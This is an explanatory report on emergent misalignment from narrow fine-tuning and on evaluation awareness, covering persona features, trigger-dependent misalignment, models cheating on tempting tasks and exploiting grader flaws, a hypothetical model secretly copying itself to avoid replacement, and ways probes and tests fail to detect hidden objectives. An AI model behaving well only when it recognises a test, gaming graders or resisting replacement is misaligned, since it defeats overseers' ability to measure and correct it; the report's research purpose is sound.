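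The evidence for distance has weaknesses. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation, and in three of their four datasets the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. Distance also did not predict how rewording a question would change the answer. The evidence doesn't rule out a persona feature either, since how close a question is to the examples could determine how strongly it activates one. In that case, the feature could still be the mediator, with distance as a moderator.

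Researchers can also predict the spread without looking inside the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. They combined these ratings with how often each fault had emerged in earlier training and how prone the model already was to it. For new datasets and five models stronger than any used to build the method, the forecasts had an AUC-ROC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading AI models that read a sample of the data and guessed. The study measured misbehaviour with a multiple-choice test, which may not match behaviour in conversation. Still, anyone who proposes using a persona feature to forecast misbehaviour should show that it adds accuracy to forecasts based on reading the data.

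### Where narrow training stays narrow

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the only two instruction-tuned open models with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

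Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%. Human-written text seems less likely to cause misalignment than text written by language models. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web pages about villains and domination, which did not reliably cause misalignment even though the pages strongly activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages did reliably cause it.

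The effect also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, with a low-rank method that trains only a small set of added ones. After training on insecure code, 3.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned with the low-rank method, but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. They suggest that a model trained with little capacity reuses the persona as a shortcut, while a fully fine-tuned model can learn to write insecure code separately. If so, the training method moderates the link from treatment to mediator.

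Even the original, supposedly harmless control, insecure code written for a security course, can produce misaligned answers. In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, it did so in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code without that context.

Misbehaviour learned from insecure code spreads to other tasks most reliably in very large models, but apart from OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, the tests of persona features above used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, instead of making one harmful character stronger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the question as open.

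### How easily the effect reverses

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. This fits the idea that both kinds of training act on the same mediator.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their result comes from one model, so it does not overturn the finding for GPT-4o, but it shows that a superficial feature of the data can make a model appear to have recovered.

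A low rate of misbehaviour after retraining can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which Betley co-wrote, tested later training on helpful and harmless examples, along with two methods of prevention. With any of the three, a model could look safe on standard questions but still misbehave broadly when the context contained certain triggers, which were hard to list in advance.

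## From an AI system's tests to its deployment

Developers test an AI system before release to find out how it will behave in everyday use. This is another extrapolation, from the tests (the study setting) to deployment (the target). It is unusually difficult because the system may recognise which setting it is in. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can change its behaviour and should be much more common in tests than in real use.

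### The argument from tests to deployment

A developer who relies on test results reasons roughly as follows:

1. The system misbehaved in a share p of the tests, and the graders noticed whenever it did.
2. The developer ran enough tests for p to be a good estimate.
3. Customers will use the same system that the developer tested.
4. Real tasks have the same kinds of inputs, tools, length and stakes as the tests, or these differences don't affect behaviour.
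5. The system takes real tasks for tests as often as it recognises actual tests, or this recognition doesn't affect its behaviour.
6. The system will therefore misbehave in about a share p of real tasks.

Premise 1 is doubtful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by reading the record of each agent's steps.

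We can check whether premise 2 holds with arithmetic. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model does harm at rate p or at half that rate. It takes about 4.6/p tests, all without harm, to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, according to a formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). That is 458 tests if p is 1%, and about 46,000 if p is 1 in 10,000.

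Premise 3 can fail even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two newest products share one model, but only Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. So a test of Fable with those safeguards is weak evidence about Mythos.

Premise 4 covers the most differences. Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent might learn the same fact from one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it what it would do.

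| | Questionnaire | Agent in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description of the relevant facts | Many messages and files, mostly irrelevant |
| Tools | None, or a choice between set answers | Programs that send messages, run code and change files |
| Length | Often one reply | Up to thousands of steps |
| Stakes | A score | Other people's money, data and work |
| Signs of a test | Often obvious | Few |

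Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that answers might still turn out to predict agents' behaviour.

If premise 5 fails, adding more tests may not help. Imagine an unsafe model that misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognised no tests, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each test, that chance would be 61%. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test, all the tests together reveal little more than that strategy.

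### Evidence of a gap

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control, such as deception and self-preservation. None of the studies had high external validity, and many used artificial settings. On balance, the evidence was slightly against systems available up to mid-2025 having situational awareness, which includes evaluation awareness. Newer models recognise tests often enough that this finding is out of date.

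Test scores can also understate what a system can do. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks caused an airline customer-service test to understate leading agents' reliability by nearly 50%. But they also cite a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming test.

These studies give good reasons to expect a gap, but they don't measure how often the same model misbehaves in each setting.

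### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported signs of test awareness in 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. According to the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model's output so often identified them as tests.

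The problem grew in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and that the model did not always put it into words, as Anthropic had found with Opus 4.8. According to the news site Forkast, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These percentages come from different tests, so they show only roughly how fast awareness has increased.

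Researchers can also look in a model's activations for awareness of being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that distinguished test prompts from real ones. The probes classed existing deception tests as test-like, so the model may already represent those tests as artificial.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in six open models. Their probes had an AUC-ROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, which is well above chance but leaves many errors. The models hardly ever expressed awareness of being tested in their answers. Another AI system judged 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them and a clear statement of it in at most 0.2%. The two measures barely agreed on which prompts the models recognised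 as tests. Their rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models, a random direction in the activations gave about as high a correlation as the probe.

One explanation is that models often recognise tests without saying so, and another is that the probes measure something other than this recognition. Heidari and colleagues compared real conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in style and subject as well as purpose. A probe that detects the style of benchmark questions would score well on this comparison, but it would miss a realistic test and could flag a real user who writes in that style.

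The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more elaborate measure used in the newest Claude system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

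This figure counts only transcripts in which the model recognised a test and changed its behaviour as a result, so it isn't the share of tests that the model recognised. It also doesn't show whether the model's choices became better or worse. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

### How much behaviour changes with awareness

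The clearest figures for a current model come from a small experiment by another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The new model therefore seems much more sensitive to signs of a test. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. The 34% was also measured in a test, which the model may sometimes have recognised without being told.

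Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0% of the time on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws. Perhaps the model has learned to recognise traps more than it has learned not to cheat, though one ordinary task is weak evidence for this.

Experiments that alter a model's recognition that it is being tested change how safely it behaves, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that the size and direction of the change vary between models. Tests will overstate the safety of a model that behaves well in order to pass, and understate the safety of one that complies with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake.

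GPT-6 Astra's good test results are hard to interpret because the model may have known it was being tested. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This could be a real improvement, or Astra could have recognised the test more often. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo concluded from its own tests that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

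### Predicting deployment from recognised and unrecognised tests

If developers knew how often a model recognises tests, they could correct for it with the transport formula, which weights the study's outcomes at each level of a mediator by how often that level occurs in the target. The selection diagram would have a square pointing to evaluation awareness, because tests and real tasks prompt it at different rates, but no square pointing to behaviour.

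Take an invented model that recognises 60% of its tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of the others. In real use, it suspects a test 5% of the time. The rates of misbehaviour are then

- in tests: 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.026
- in deployment: 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048

The tests show 2.6%, but the prediction for deployment is 4.8%. A developer who reported the test figure would understate the problem by almost half, even after running very many tests.

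If awareness of being tested makes the model misbehave more, the correction lowers the predicted rate. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognises and 1% of the others. If its overall rate in the tests were 3.4%, the predicted rate for deployment would be 1.2%.

The prediction depends almost entirely on the tests that the model doesn't recognise, and these become scarcer as models improve. If a model recognised 950 of 1,000 tests and behaved perfectly in the other 50, its true rate of misbehaviour when unaware could be almost 6%. If it recognised every test, the formula could not be used. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often stated that it was in a test.

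### Where the prediction can fail

The measure of awareness may be inaccurate. Suppose a probe catches 70% of the cases in which the invented model suspects a test and wrongly flags 20% of the others, in both settings. It would flag half the tests, with misbehaviour in 1.64% of the flagged ones and 3.56% of the rest. In deployment it would flag 22.5% of tasks. The formula would then predict

0.225 × 0.0164 + 0.775 × 0.0356 = 0.031

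The prediction is 3.1% instead of 4.8%, much closer to the misleading test result. Researchers who knew the two error rates could correct for them. But to learn those rates, they would need cases where they already knew whether the model suspected a test. The rates might also change in deployment, where the text looks different.

Unrecognised tests may differ from real tasks in other ways. Perhaps awareness has no effect on the invented model, and the 60% of tests that it recognises are crude traps that rarely lead it to misbehave, while the remaining 40% are subtle and lead it to misbehave more often. The test results would be the same. If only one real task in ten resembled the subtle tests and the rest offered no chance to misbehave, the true rate in deployment would be 0.5%, and the formula's 4.8% would be nearly ten times too high. Family income caused the same kind of error with the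 iron tablets. Here, the type of test influences both the mediator (awareness) and the outcome (misbehaviour). The developer could fix this by applying the formula separately to each type of task, if they knew which types matter.

Other paths may lead from the setting to the behaviour. Suppose a test lasts one hour and a real session ten, and that each hour carries a separate risk of 5% if the model suspects no test and 1% if it does. The chance of misbehaviour at some point in a session would be

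0.95 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 0.39

A correction for awareness alone would miss nearly all of this.

Finally, a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not have the same effect in real use as in a test. A model that suspects a test because a user's request is strange might behave differently from one that has found the grading program. This hardly affects the example, where the model suspects only 5% of real tasks, but it would matter for a model that often mistook real tasks for tests.

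### Should safety claims require internal evidence?

A model that hides a dangerous objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model is free of hidden objectives or deception, although laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence of this. They accept that behavioural tests are enough for narrower claims, for example that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within certain limits.

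They cite evidence that looking inside a model can help. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data, but because the other teams had that data, it is hard to credit the tools alone. Huang and colleagues used internal variables to predict wrong answers to altered prompts, which is further evidence that such variables can carry information beyond familiar tests.

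However, Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. Barez and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The research agenda in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), includes validating internal indicators before anyone treats them as safety metrics.

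Internal evidence needs serious validation because it also has to carry over from tests to deployment. Researchers build and check a probe on examples where they know the answer, and those examples are usually artificial. Even if the probe stayed accurate in deployment, most of its alarms could be false when the behaviour is rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 105 false alarms for every real one. The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that the model has no other route to the same behaviour. When researchers suppressed persona features during fine-tuning, for instance, misalignment eventually returned by other routes.

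Realistic tests avoid some of these problems because they measure the behaviour itself. Developers can have a new model redo real tasks from the past, with the same files and messages, which should make the inputs more like those in deployment and leave fewer signs of a test. But a replay diverges from the original once the model takes a different step, and developers have to simulate the model's tools from then on. Real use is the most direct evidence, and developers already monitor some of it. OpenAI says it monitors every step that Astra and similar models take when used within the company, including their written reasoning.

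Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened or, at best, while it is happening. Uuk and colleagues recommend both realistic tests and monitoring, but warn that nobody may be able to detect or reverse the most severe incidents. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically.

At present, internal evidence is more useful for checking tests than for replacing them. A probe can show which tests a model recognises as artificial, so that developers can improve them or report their results separately. If developers rewrite a test only until the probe stops flagging it, however, the model may still recognise it. Requiring developers to report misbehaviour separately for recognised and unrecognised tests, and to state how accurately they measured recognition, would be a modest demand and would supply the figures that cheema found missing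 for Mythos 5.2. Nobody can yet provide internal proof that a model has no hidden objectives, so developers could not meet a requirement for it. Seth and Sankarapu propose no immediate legal mandate, but they want legal texts to limit the weight of behavioural evidence, and they want outside evaluators to have enough access to run probes and interchange interventions.

Developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case as numbered claims. It argues that severe misalignment is unlikely to pervade the company's models undetected, based on tests, experience with earlier models, and how Anthropic trained the new ones. It argues separately about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such an argument doesn't depend on any single premise, but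 it still needs revising when the evidence changes. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### What would be enough for one narrow behaviour

A broad claim such as "this model is safe" covers too many mechanisms and settings for any of these methods. A narrow claim is more manageable. Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent working on its own software will delete a failing test, instead of fixing the code, in fewer than one session in 1,000. A sufficient argument would contain

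- **A reliable way to detect the behaviour.** The company logs every change to its tests, and people check a random sample of sessions to learn how many deletions the automatic search misses.
- **Enough realistic sessions.** About 3,000 independent sessions without a deletion would support the claim with 95% confidence. If the search caught only 80% of deletions, it would take about 3,700.
- **Results split by awareness.** The 3,000 sessions should be ones in which the model did not suspect a test, according to a measure whose errors are known for this kind of work. Sessions in which it did suspect one would show whether awareness matters.
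- **A search for other paths.** The company varies the length of sessions, the tools, the difficulty of the bug and the pressure of deadlines, and checks that the rate stays low in each combination that is common in real use.
- **Internal evidence where it helps.** If researchers have found a variable that leads the model to delete tests, they check by interchange intervention that it has the same effect in realistic sessions, and look for deletions that occur without it.
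- **Limits on the claim.** It applies to one version of the model with specified tools, and the company repeats the relevant checks when either changes.

The company could then release the agent to a few teams and count deletions in real sessions. This would test the prediction directly at little risk, because a deleted test is easy to notice and restore. After a few thousand sessions, the company would hardly need to extrapolate from its tests. If the harm were too serious to allow even once, the company couldn't run such a trial. It would have to rely on tests that the model doesn't distinguish from real use, knowledge of the model's mechanism, and safeguards that work even if both are wrong.
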